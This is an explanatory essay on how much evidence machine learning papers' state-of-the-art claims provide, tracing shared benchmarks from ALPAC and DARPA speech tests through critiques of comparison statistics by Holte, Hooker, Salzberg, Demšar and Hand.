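# Machine learning papers that claim only to beat other systems, and what their results are worth as evidence

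## What a paper says when it claims only to beat other systems

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The main claim of many papers in the field is that a new method scores higher than earlier ones on a shared test, such as labeling photographs, translating sentences or answering exam questions. The higher score may come from the new idea, from luck, or from adjusting the new system more carefully than the old ones, and a reader often cannot tell which from the paper alone.

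A paper that claims only to beat other systems usually names a task and a weakness of earlier methods, describes a new method, and gives a table of scores with the best number in each column in bold. A shorter table then shows how the method scores with one part removed. The paper says little about why the task matters. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Of these, 96 presented performance as a merit of the work. No need in society that the work might serve was mentioned in 68, and only 4 argued rigorously for such a link. Because these were the most cited papers and not a random sample, the figures are better evidence of what the field admires than of what it ordinarily produces.

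Papers can include equally little about why their method works. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that authors often present speculation as explanation. One of their examples is batch normalization, which rescales the signals passing between the layers of a neural network. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift of those signals during training, but never specified how to measure the drift. Later authors repeated this explanation as well known, while other work suggested it was wrong. A result can hold up even if its authors explained it wrongly, and batch normalization stayed in wide use.

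Many papers have other aims. Some introduce a new test, and usually run existing systems on it to find out where they fail, without needing a new method. Others test an explanation. Lipton and Steinhardt praise a study of a reading-comprehension test that uses news passages. The study found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, that only 2% required several sentences, and that simple models did better than complicated ones. These findings show what the test measures, which a ranking of systems would not have shown.

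Wanting the highest score is also reasonable. In *The obsession with SOTA needs to stop*, an otherwise angry blog post, Beckham grants that an engineer who has to deploy a system, for instance in a self-driving car, should care a great deal about which one performs best. But it is hard to know when a table of scores shows which system that is.

### The vocabulary of a results table

Suppose a team has written a program that names the species of an animal in a photograph, and its paper contains this table. The scores are the percentages of photographs for which each program named the correct species.

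| Method | Birds | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 78.2 | 70.5 |
| Method A | 90.1 | 83.0 |
| Method B | 90.6 | 83.9 |
| New method | **91.4** | **84.3** |
| New method without its new module | 90.9 | 84.0 |

Each column is a benchmark, a fixed dataset and scoring rule on which researchers compare different systems. In this example, each benchmark has a held-out test set of 1,000 photographs, which the team used only to score the finished program, not to train or tune it. The top three rows are baselines, the existing or simple methods the team compares with its own. Before the paper appeared, method B's 90.6% was the state of the art (SOTA) on the bird benchmark, meaning the best score reported until then. If the benchmark has a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score, the new method now ranks first. The team makes an outperformance claim when it writes in its abstract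 that its method beats A and B on both benchmarks.

The lead over method B is 8 photographs in 1,000 for birds and 4 for insects. Training a program involves chance, for example in the numbers it starts from, and a number called the random seed fixes how these chance steps turn out. With another seed, the same program might name five more birds correctly, or five fewer. The team also had to choose settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the program makes at each step. Trying out such settings is called hyperparameter tuning. If the team tried 200 settings for its own method and copied method B's score from an older paper, some of the lead may come from the tuning rather than the method.

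The bottom row is an ablation, a test in which the team removed one part of its method to see how much of the gain that part causes. Without the new module, the paper's main subject, the program still reaches 90.9% on birds. So the module accounts for 0.5 points of the 0.8-point lead over method B, and the other 0.3 points come from something else in the new program that the paper may not discuss.

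Some doubts concern things the results table doesn't show. One is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. If the bird photographs were already on the web with their labels, a program trained on web images may have been trained on the answers. Another is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A benchmark of sharp, well-lit bird portraits has little construct validity as a test of recognising a wren in a hedge. A reproduction is a second run of the paper's experiments, with the authors' code or a new implementation, to check whether the result is 91.4% again.

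### How many papers make the claim

Oh (2026), in *Position*, searched the abstracts of papers that six large conferences accepted from 2021 to 2025 for the phrase "state-of-the-art" and its variants. Oh describes the share of papers containing it as "frequently exceeding 30% at major venues". The share exceeded 30% in 13 of the 30 yearly counts, but at only two of the six conferences in 2025.

| Conference | Main field | 2021 | 2025 |
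|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Computer vision | 53% | 41% |
| AAAI | Artificial intelligence in general | 37% | 36% |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 25% | 28% |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 29% | 24% |
| ICML | Machine learning | 22% | 23% |
| ACL | Language processing | 33% | 20% |

Across the six conferences together, the share of abstracts with the phrase fell from 33% to 29%. The number of such abstracts still doubled, from about 2,900 to almost 6,000, because the conferences accepted far more papers at the end of the period than at the start. Computer vision's lead fits the findings of Jiang, August and colleagues (2025). *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* used word lists to sort 226,600 abstracts by the merits researchers stressed, and found that vision researchers stressed performance, generalisation and novelty. The study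 counted understanding a phenomenon as a separate merit, and it was not among those that vision researchers stressed.

Oh's total includes abstracts that say state-of-the-art models fail on some task, even if the paper proposes no method, and leaves out those that say "our model achieves the best performance". Reading papers by hand avoids both errors and gives much higher numbers. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) reports 73 claims to the state of the art in a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a conference on language processing. Of these, 34 were for the best score overall and 39 for the best score in a restricted setting, such as learning from a handful of examples. New datasets appeared in 27 papers, and 17 analysed existing work. One paper could belong to several types, so the 73 claims come from slightly fewer papers. Oh's search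 found the phrase in 30% of abstracts at ACL that same year. The two conferences accepted different papers but serve the same field, so the gap suggests that a keyword search of abstracts misses a large part of the claims.

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference on programs trained to classify medical scans or outline structures in them. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods and put the best score in bold. The median lead was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the outlining papers included a test of statistical significance.

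The hand counts are probably closer to the truth for papers that propose a method, but even they record only what authors claimed. Aitken and colleagues found one paper that claimed the state of the art in its abstract, although its method did worse than an earlier one on nearly every measure, by 18.8% on average.

### Five claims that a win might support

When an author calls a method state-of-the-art, readers may take this to mean any of four things that Oh lists: its average score is better, the improvement is large enough to matter, it wins on most tasks, and a small change to the benchmark would not reverse the ranking. Authors normally check only the average. When Oh tested leading models on ten leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons lacked at least one of the other three properties.

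Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, goes further and arranges the possible claims as a ladder. With the bird program as the example, its steps are these:

1. A numerical claim: the program scored 91.4%.
2. A comparative claim: it beats methods A and B under matched conditions.
3. A mechanistic claim: the new module, and not some other difference, caused the gain.
4. A generalisation claim: the gain survives a change of cameras, places or species, and shows up in independent tests.
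5. A problem-progress claim: people who need to identify birds can now do it better, or understand better what makes it hard.

Each step needs evidence that the one below it does not. Qiu thinks a leaderboard normally establishes the first two at most, and a table of scores alone does not establish even the comparison. Qiu writes a score as S(F; B, Π, T, C), where F is the method, B is how the benchmark was built, Π is the evaluation protocol, T is the tuning procedure and C is the computing and other resources allowed. Two rows of a table show a difference between two methods only if B, Π, T and C are the same for both. If the new method had ten times the tuning, the difference in score is partly due to T. This is why Qiu calls SOTA "a relation, not a property". A method holds the record for a given dataset, measure, budget and date.

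The invented table gives a little evidence for the third and fourth steps. Its bottom row suggests that the module does something, at least on these photographs, and the insect column shows the lead recurring on a second test, though at half the size. The table gives no evidence for the fifth step, and that gap matters in Qiu's field. Researchers who want to sharpen low-resolution images often make their test inputs by shrinking good photographs with software. A real camera loses detail in its lens and sensor and adds noise, so a program can become excellent at undoing the shrinking but still do poorly on images from a camera.

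A method can be useful before anyone has established why it works. Batch normalization helped people train networks while the explanation of its mechanism was in doubt. But when the mechanism is unknown, someone has to demonstrate the usefulness directly, because it does not follow from the score.

### How far a win should change a reader's mind

The evidential value of a result is how far it should change a reader's belief that the method is better. Probability theory gives this an exact form, the likelihood ratio:

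likelihood ratio = P(reported win, if the method is better) ÷ P(reported win, if it is no better)

A method is "better" here if it would also score higher on fresh examples of the same kind, with both systems tuned equally. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the method is better after a win are the odds before the win multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the win if the method is better divided by the probability of the win if it isn't. If this ratio is 1, the win is no evidence about whether the method is better.

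Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new methods are better than the ones they replace, and that 90% of those 300 produce a win that can be reported. That makes 270 wins. Suppose also that 60% of the 700 methods that are no better produce a reported win, because their authors tuned them harder than the old ones or picked a lucky run. That adds 420 wins. Of the 690 wins, 270 come from better methods, so a reader who sees a reported win should raise the probability that the method is better from 30% to 39%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5.

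If methods that are no better win only 10% of the time, they contribute 70 wins, and the other 270 of the 340 wins come from methods that are better. The ratio is then 9, and the same bold number raises the probability that the method is better to 79%.

Making the test better at detecting real improvements helps much less. If every truly better method won, and the others still won 60% of the time, the chance that a winning method is truly better would rise only from 39% to 42%. This chance also depends on how many new methods are better to begin with. If only one in ten is, a winning method has a 50% chance of being better, even when better methods are nine times as likely to win as the others.

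This is also why a significance test does not settle whether the new method is better. As Christodoulou and colleagues explain, a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the reported one if the new method were no better. Readers easily mistake it for the probability that the method is no better, given the result. In the example where methods that are no better win 10% of the time, 70 of the 340 winners, or 21%, are no better.

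How much a win is worth as evidence also depends on what the reader wants to know. A program can win fairly on portraits of birds and still be useless for birds in a hedge. For a reader who cares about birds in hedges, the same results table is weaker evidence, because programs that are useless there often win even when nobody has tuned unfairly.

All the rates in this example are invented. The answer is most sensitive to how often a method that is no better than the others still wins, and the following sections cover what raises that rate.

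## 1966 to 1992: how shared tests became the measure of research

Before researchers had shared tests, the people who built a system usually chose the examples used to demonstrate it, so a weak system could look as impressive as a strong one. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English. The translations read well, but the builders had designed the program only for a small, restricted set of sentences. US defence and intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation then funded about ten years of machine translation research.

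### ALPAC and Pierce's letter

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise those agencies. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired it. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), judged translation research mainly by its practical aim of making translation cheaper or better. It found that there were more human translators than the government had work for, and that there was no useful machine translation of general scientific text.

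*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) recounts that the committee printed recent output from four programs beside twelve sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older translations were easier to read. Hutchins considers this unfair because the four programs were translating text they had not been prepared for, and two of them were still prototypes. The objection is sound. The old and new samples also came from different texts, so comparing them could not show whether ten years of work had improved translation programs.

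ALPAC commissioned one careful test, in which the psychologist John Carroll evaluated human and machine translations. From the results, the committee assumed that readers took twice as long to read unedited machine output as human translation, and calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Its first recommendation was to support practical methods for evaluating translations. US government funding for machine translation largely stopped for about twenty years, although Hutchins notes that projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s.

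Pierce turned to speech recognition, the conversion of spoken words into text, in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* that was much ruder than the report. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a pioneer of the field, quotes Pierce on how researchers got their money: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." Pierce's more serious complaint was that the work taught nobody anything, and he called it "an experience, not an experiment". He wrote that a typical researcher relied on inspiration or untested rules to build an elaborate system, which then did very little or failed for obscure reasons.

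Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research. Furui (2015) says that it resumed only some years later, when a researcher arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than ALPAC, and that most American researchers retreated to small problems, such as recognising a few isolated words from one speaker. The letter cannot have been the only cause, though, because DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, paid for a speech programme until the mid-1970s and only then stopped for about ten years.

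Researchers in neighbouring fields had the same trouble telling progress from promises. Kenneth Church, a graduate student in computational linguistics in the late 1970s, describes the period in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019). At the end of each grant, researchers declared the problems in their last proposal solved and promised something more ambitious. By 1988 the field officially considered all of syntax solved, and Church was nervous about presenting a paper on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, but the audience welcomed a program that worked. Reviewers gave high grades to papers from their own school of thought and low grades to the others, and there was no agreed result that anyone could use to overrule them.

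### The common task in speech recognition

Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which began work on dictation in 1972, answered Pierce by comparing different methods on the same training and test recordings and scoring them by computer. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, made this practice a condition of funding for many laboratories. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) argues that no other kind of speech and language programme could have won American funding at the time.

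The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), soon to become the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests. David Pallett of NBS set out the rules for June 1988 in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*. They worked like this:

1. All teams had the same task, to transcribe sentences that people had read aloud for a collection called Resource Management. The sentences, about naval ships, used 991 different words.
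2. Researchers from several teams agreed on standard training recordings of 72 speakers for programs that had to understand strangers. They left out the 12 speakers in the coming test, because a program that had already learned a test speaker's voice would have had an unfair advantage.
3. NBS chose 300 sentences that no earlier test had used, 25 from each of the 12 speakers, and sent them to the teams. It held back a separate set of recordings for later years.
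4. Each team ran its own program on these sentences, scored the output with software from NBS, and made the output available to NBS for further analysis.
5. The teams reported their results at a DARPA meeting, speaker by speaker, and explained how their systems worked.

The score counts three kinds of error. The program may put a wrong word in place of the right one (a substitution, S), leave a word out (a deletion, D) or add one (an insertion, I). If the speaker said N words, then

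error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose the speaker says "show all ships near San-Diego", which counts as five words, and the program prints "show ships near the San-Diego". The program dropped "all" and added "the", so its error rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, even though it got four of the five words right.

Even this simple count needed shared rules. In the first tests, in March 1987, the program from the company BBN treated "San Diego" as two words, while the official word list treated it as one. Carnegie Mellon University's program sometimes printed "CITRUS-1", its internal name for one pronunciation of "citrus". Without common rules, a scorer could have marked correct answers wrong, or a team could have chosen whichever convention suited its program.

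The test conditions mattered even more. Every team had to run its program twice, once with a grammar that limited which words could follow which, and once without. The grammar made each step about as hard as choosing among 60 equally likely words, instead of 991. In the October 1987 tests, the best results had about 96% of the words right, while the worst, without a grammar, had about 20%. A score of 96% therefore meant very little unless the team also reported the conditions of the test. Teams could not change any other setting between the two runs, so the difference between the scores measured the effect of the grammar.

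The scoring method was open to inspection, so an outsider could find its faults. Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher in Ottawa, simulated programs with known errors and scored them the same way. For a good program the counts were almost exact. For a very bad one, the method reported insertions at 73% of the words spoken when the true figure was 100%, and deletions at 0.2% when the true figure was 27%. The method matched the program's output to the spoken sentence in whichever way gave the lowest total penalty for errors, so it often counted a missing word and an extra word as a single substitution. This understated the errors of weak programs but hardly affected a comparison between two strong ones.

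Pallett also listed mistakes that NBS had made. It had picked sentences in blocks, in the order each speaker had recorded them. People tend to read carefully at the start of a session and more casually later, so a block from late in a session could lower every program's scores. The ranking of the teams was more reliable than the scores, since all the programs were tested on the same sentences.

The 1987 tests also provided a check on demonstrations. Volunteers visited BBN and Carnegie Mellon and spoke to the programs through a microphone. The programs made about as many errors with the volunteers as with the recorded speakers, but more than with some of the highly experienced speakers who gave demonstrations at some laboratories. People who had seen only a demonstration would therefore have overestimated the programs.

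Many researchers disliked the new regime, and Liberman recalls complaints that it was like being back in kindergarten. But it gave DARPA evidence of gradual progress, which it could use to defend the funding for years before there was a product to sell. Liberman also credits the method with letting many small improvements add up, until speech recognition and machine translation became usable without any major breakthrough. This second claim is harder to establish, because computers also became much faster over the same decades, and Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, count hardware among the reasons for the later success. The steady fall in error rates shows that the systems improved, but not how much of the improvement came from the shared tests.

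### Messages, documents and downloaded datasets

The arrangement soon spread to written language. From 1987 a US Navy research centre organised the Message Understanding Conferences, for programs that pick out facts from short texts. The first meeting did not formally score the programs. By the third, in 1991, teams worked on news reports about terrorism in Latin America. Their programs had to fill in a form for each attack, with entries such as the place, the target and the people responsible. The organisers then compared the entries with forms that human readers had completed.

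Researchers in text retrieval, the search for documents that answer a query, needed less persuading to use shared tests. Church and Hestness say that these researchers had promoted such tests since the 1960s, and that reviewers in the field accepted good results from any school of thought. But the field lacked a test on a realistic scale until 1992, when NIST held the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). There, 25 groups searched the same two gigabytes of text, far more than earlier test collections held.

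Nobody could read that much text to find every relevant document, so NIST reversed the usual order. The programs searched first, and human assessors then read only the documents that each program had ranked highest. From these judgments NIST calculated precision, the share of the retrieved documents that were relevant, and recall, the share of the relevant documents that the program had retrieved. Documents that nobody has read count as irrelevant, so a later program gets no credit for finding a relevant document that every earlier one missed. The judgments are therefore fairest to the programs that took part. TREC asks participants to sign a promise not to advertise their results, which gives them less reason to enter just to win.

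Tests of this kind needed data that a single laboratory could rarely afford. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues explain in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022) that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because researchers' limited access to shareable data was holding the field back. IBM had already given away a large collection of Canadian parliamentary debates in English and French, which its translation group had used for training.

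Machine learning researchers came to share data in a different way. In 1987 David Aha and fellow graduate students at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), started an archive of datasets that anyone could download. One of the best-known datasets contains measurements of 150 iris flowers, from which a program learns to tell three species apart. Researchers could now test new methods on the same data as everyone else, including medical records and votes in Congress.

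A year later Pat Langley, also at Irvine, published an editorial in the journal *Machine Learning* titled "Machine Learning as an Experimental Science". Langley argued that most learning programs were too complicated to analyse by mathematics alone, so researchers had to experiment on them. That meant varying the method or the data and measuring how performance changed, so one successful run did not count as an experiment. Langley also wanted more than a ranking of methods. Adding errors to the training examples step by step, for instance, can show when one method starts to do worse than another, and may suggest why.

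The archive made it much easier to produce a ranking than to run an experiment of that kind. It supplied the data but had no equivalent of NBS. The correct answers came with the examples, and each author chose which examples to use for training and testing and which rival methods to include.

### When authors run the test themselves

The results table in a typical machine learning paper resembles the UCI arrangement more than the DARPA one. The two arrangements differ in who makes the decisions that can bias a comparison.

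| Decision | DARPA speech test, June 1988 | Typical results table in a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | NBS | The authors, from public benchmarks |
| Tuning of the rival systems | The rival teams | The authors, or whoever produced the score they copied |
| Scoring rules | Agreed in advance | The authors, within the customs of the field |
| Reporting of a poor result | Expected at the next meeting | Up to the authors |

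How well the rival systems are tuned probably matters most. At a DARPA meeting, every system came from people who wanted it to do well and knew how to get the best out of it. In a paper, the authors often run the rival systems themselves, and may tune them less than their own without meaning to cheat.

A public test set also lets an author who loses change the method and try again on the same examples, and readers see only the last attempt. NBS made this harder by choosing new sentences for each round, but could not rule it out, because the teams ran their programs in their own laboratories and NBS had to trust them not to adjust anything after seeing the test recordings. The ImageNet image-recognition competition later partly addressed this problem by keeping the answers to its test set secret.

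All these safeguards lower the chance that a method wins without being better, but they do much less to show why it won. The programs at a DARPA meeting differed in dozens of ways at once, so the teams could tell from the scores which program was best, but not which idea had made it best. To find that out, the other teams had to listen to the winners' explanation and try the idea in their own systems. If the error rate fell there too, that was better evidence for the idea than the original win.

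## 1993 to 2012: the first objections

By the early 1990s, anyone with a new learning program could download a dozen datasets from the UCI archive and publish a table showing that it beat other programs. Over the next twenty years, a few researchers asked what such tables were worth. Some examined the datasets, some the statistics, and some whether the winning programs were useful after publication.

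### How little the datasets demanded

Robert Holte, a computer scientist at the University of Ottawa, compared a leading learning program, C4, with a deliberately crude one, 1R. C4 builds a decision tree, which classifies an example through a series of questions about it, each depending on the previous answer. 1R uses only one attribute. Given four measurements of an iris, it might name the species from petal width alone.

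Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, ran 1R and C4 on 14 datasets from the archive and on altered versions of two of them. Each program learned from a random two thirds of the examples and classified the rest, and Holte averaged the results of 25 such splits. 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4 on average. Much of that gap came from two datasets, on chess endgames and soybean diseases. Without those two, the average gap was 3.1 points.

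| Dataset | Always guessing the most common class | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Irises | 33.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Votes in Congress | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

A paper that compared C4 only with guessing could report a lead of 60 points on the iris data, but a single petal measurement gives almost all of that lead. On the breast cancer data, C4's full tree was less than two points more accurate than always guessing the same class. Holte also collected published accuracies for these datasets. Excluding chess, a quick calculation with 1R predicted the median published accuracy to within 1.3 points on average, so a reader could estimate the typical score for a dataset without knowing anything about the programs that had produced it.

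Holte thought that at least nine of the 16 datasets were typical of problems people really have, which counts against the objection that the archive was too easy. Researchers had probably adapted only two, chess and soybeans, to suit learning programs, and 1R did worst on those. Holte granted that some real problems, such as predicting the structure of a protein, are hard, and did not want anyone to abandon complicated methods. Holte proposed using 1R as a baseline, so that a complicated rule would be justified only if it was more accurate.

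### Winning a race and learning why

John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University worked on search algorithms rather than machine learning, but papers in his field had the same form. A researcher devised an algorithm, compared it with known ones on standard problems, and published if it won. *Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) called this competitive testing. It shows which algorithm is faster but not why. Hooker wanted researchers to find the reason by running controlled experiments, which he called scientific testing.

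Part of the complaint was that nobody can make these comparisons fair. No amount of tuning is obviously right, either for an author's own program or for its rivals. The selection of test problems is also biased, even when everyone is honest. Problems usually become known through papers that introduce a new algorithm, and those papers appear only if the algorithm does well on the problems. Once a set of problems is standard, an algorithm with different strengths does badly on it and its inventor gives up, even if the algorithm is actually better.

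Even a fair competition, like the DARPA tests, cannot show which of the winning system's many techniques made it the best. Hooker compared relying on such competitions to learning about engineering materials only by building whole bridges and seeing which was strongest.

His example of the alternative concerns a type of logic puzzle. The solver gets a list of conditions, such as "A or B is true" and "A is false or B is true", and must make each letter true or false so that all the conditions hold. A common algorithm picks a letter, tries it as true, simplifies the remaining conditions, and goes back to try false if it meets a contradiction. Researchers suspected that the rule for picking the next letter was the key to its speed. Hooker and a colleague, V. Vinay, tested why some rules work better than others:

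1. They put different picking rules into the same plain program, so that nothing else varied.
2. They wrote down two possible explanations. Good rules might make the choice most likely to leave a solvable puzzle, or the choice that simplifies the puzzle most.
3. They turned each explanation into a mathematical model and worked out which rules should do best if it were true.
4. They ran the rules. The results contradicted the first explanation and agreed with the second.

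This study gave the designer of the next program a goal, even though it contributed nothing by the usual standard, since other researchers had already published faster programs.

Hooker recommended a factorial design for finding out which puzzles are hard. The experimenter lists properties that might matter, such as the size of the puzzle and whether it has a solution, and generates a batch of puzzles for every combination of their values. Three properties with two possible values each require eight batches. Comparing batches that differ in only one property shows its effect, and comparing the full set shows whether that effect depends on the other properties.

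The method depends on the experimenter thinking of the right properties. Hooker notes that random puzzles tend to be hard when the number of conditions per letter is near a certain value, yet practical puzzles with that same value vary widely in difficulty, because their difficulty also depends on something that random puzzles rarely contain. Machine learning has a further problem, because nobody in 1995 could generate photographs of birds to order, as one can generate logic puzzles. Hooker still saw a use for races in development, where someone has to choose a finished product, but he thought researchers had confused development with research.

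### Many tests and a few lucky wins

A race can also have a winner when the runners are equally good. At the usual 5% level, a significance test reports a difference between two equally good methods 5% of the time, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.95. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests and there are no real differences, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false win is therefore

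1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

*On Comparing Classifiers* (Salzberg, 1997) used an unpublished study to show how running many significance tests can produce false positives. The study had compared 14 variants of learning programs with a default program on 11 datasets, for a total of 154 tests. If no variant differed from the default, the researchers could expect seven or eight significant results at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one was 99.96%. To reduce that chance to 5%, they would have needed to require a p-value of about 0.0003 in each test. These figures are rough because tests on the same data are not independent.

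The table also omits the tests run during tuning. Salzberg argued that every adjustment to a program counts as another experiment, so an author who tries ten settings and reports the best has run ten tests. Authors can easily avoid this by setting aside part of the training data for tuning and using the test data only at the end. Salzberg cited a 1996 survey of leading neural network journals in which only 3 of 43 papers had used separate data for tuning.

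No single author can fix the other half of the problem. Suppose 100 teams compare the same two equally good methods. About five will find a significant difference and publish it, while the rest move on. In medicine, another team can repeat a trial with new patients, but rerunning the programs on the same benchmark data reproduces the lucky result.

Salzberg recommended a better way to compare two programs, which is to count only the examples that one got right and the other got wrong. In the invented bird table, the new method got 8 more photographs right than method B out of 1,000, but the table doesn't show how many photographs only one of them got right. If there were just 8, all won by the new method, this would be quite good evidence that it was better, since two equally good programs would produce that result once in 256 tries. If there were 50 and the new method won by 29 to 21, a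 program that was no better than method B would do at least that well 16% of the time.

### Ranking methods over many datasets

A lead on one dataset is weak evidence of a lead on others, so authors usually test on several and then have to combine the results. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) examined how they did this in ICML papers from 1999 to 2003. Depending on the year, between a quarter and a half of the relevant papers used some procedure for an overall comparison. Only a few each year corrected for the number of tests.

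Averaging the scores is a poor solution, because two points on an easy dataset may not mean the same as two points on a hard one, and one extreme result can decide the average. Demšar recommended working with ranks:

1. On each dataset, rank the methods, giving 1 to the best.
2. Average each method's ranks over all the datasets.
3. Use the Friedman test, which dates from 1937, to check whether the averages differ more than they would by chance if all the methods were equally good.
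4. If they do, calculate the critical difference (CD), the smallest gap between two average ranks that counts as significant.

For k methods and N datasets,

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) ÷ 6N)

where q comes from a published table and grows with the number of methods, to allow for the extra comparisons.

Demšar tried this on four versions of C4.5, the successor to C4, over 14 datasets. The original had an average rank of 3.14, and the version with two tuned settings was ahead by 1.18, at 1.96. The Friedman test showed that the versions differed, but the critical difference for comparing every version with every other was 1.25, so the results did not show which ones differed. An author who had planned only to compare the tuned versions with the original could use a smaller critical difference, 1.16, which made the same gap significant. The result therefore depends on which comparisons the author planned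 before seeing the data, and readers have to take the author's word for that. García and Herrera (2008) later proposed more sensitive tests for comparing all the methods with one another.

The example also shows how far tuning alone can move a program up the ranking. A new method might beat the original C4.5 only because of tuning, and a test on ranks would not reveal this.

Ranks also omit the size of the gain, so a method that wins by a hundredth of a point on every dataset gets the same average rank as one that wins by ten points. The test doesn't account for how the datasets were chosen, either. In one simulation, Demšar drew sets of ten datasets from a pool of 40, with those that favoured one method more likely to be chosen. The simulation measured how sensitive the tests were to differences between methods, but an author could also create such differences by choosing favourable datasets.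 Demšar remarks that doing this in a real evaluation would count as cheating.

Some authors counted only the datasets on which a method's lead was significant. Demšar argued that small wins should count too. Suppose method A beats method B on all of 1,000 independent datasets, but never by a significant margin. Luck could explain any one of those wins but not all 1,000, so discarding them would throw away very strong evidence. Many weak results can therefore add up, provided that they are independent and nobody has selected them.

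### Hand's illusion of progress

David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, worked with banks, which use programs to predict who will repay a loan. He knew from this work that a method that wins a fair comparison may still not do better in use. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) begins by showing that the first simple method can make most of the possible improvement. If guessing gives 40% errors and the first simple method cuts this to 15%, it has gained 25 percentage points, and all later methods together can gain at most 15. In practice they gain less, because some cases are impossible to predict from the data.

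Hand randomly selected ten datasets and looked up the best published result for each. He compared these results with those of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that takes a weighted sum of the measurements and draws a straight boundary between the classes. On every dataset, the old method achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over guessing.

The remaining gain depends on finer details of the data, which are the most likely to change. Hand had records of more than 92,000 two-year loans that a large British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He built a decision tree and a linear rule from customers among the first 5,000, then applied both to later customers in order. The tree was better at first, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer. A bank would have had to wait until about then to find out which of the first 5,000 customers had repaid, so it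 would have started using the tree just as the advantage was disappearing.

Even the definition of a right answer can change. Banks commonly count customers as having defaulted once they are three months behind on payments, but in a different economy they might prefer four. A program that fits the three-month definition very closely would then have solved a slightly different problem from the one the bank has.

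*Statistical Science* printed Hand's article with four replies. In one of them, *Comment*, Friedman (2006) accepted nearly all of Hand's premises but rejected his conclusion. They interpreted the same table differently. On a dataset called Segmentation, guessing gave 76% errors, the 1936 method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. Hand saw that the old method had achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing, while Friedman saw that it made almost six times as many errors as the best method. On six of the ten datasets, the old method's error rate was at least 45% higher than the best method's. Friedman pointed out that if a program that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail.

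Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agreed about the post office, where handwriting changes slowly. In a field that changes quickly, he would not put much trust even in a drop in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, since a slight shift in the population could erase the gain. Friedman's measure is better when future cases will resemble the test cases, because costs usually rise with the number of errors, but nobody can learn from a table of scores whether future cases will resemble them. Friedman also conceded that the "best" results in Hand's table were the best of many, so some were there partly by luck, and the gap between old and new methods was probably smaller than it looked.

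The other replies brought evidence on both sides:

- Stine (2006), in *Comment*, wanted more real cases and pointed out that a small gain can be worth a lot of money. His own experience supported Hand, however. He had helped a company predict which job applicants would succeed, and it took two years to find out who had. By then the economy and the applicants had changed, and the model was a disappointment.
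- Gayler's *Comment* (2006) described credit scoring, where the nature of the work pushes practitioners towards simple methods. Hand's answer mentions that lenders regularly investigate new methods but rarely adopt them, although a small gain in accuracy would be worth a great deal to them.
- Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, added a second level of questions to the one-question rules. This usually gained less than the first level had, as Hand would expect, but on 4 of 15 datasets it gained more. On chess endgames, accuracy rose from 66% to 87%.

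Hand's argument therefore holds as a tendency, mainly where populations change. Friedman thought that some recent methods, such as combining many decision trees, were major advances, above all in science and engineering, and Hand did not deny it. They also agreed that comparisons by a method's inventors deserve suspicion. Friedman usually ignored the apparent winner and looked at how the other methods ranked, since the authors had less skill with those and less stake in how they ranked. A reader who did this with the bird table would learn that method B is slightly ahead of method A, but would learn little about the new method.

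### Ten years of improvements in text retrieval

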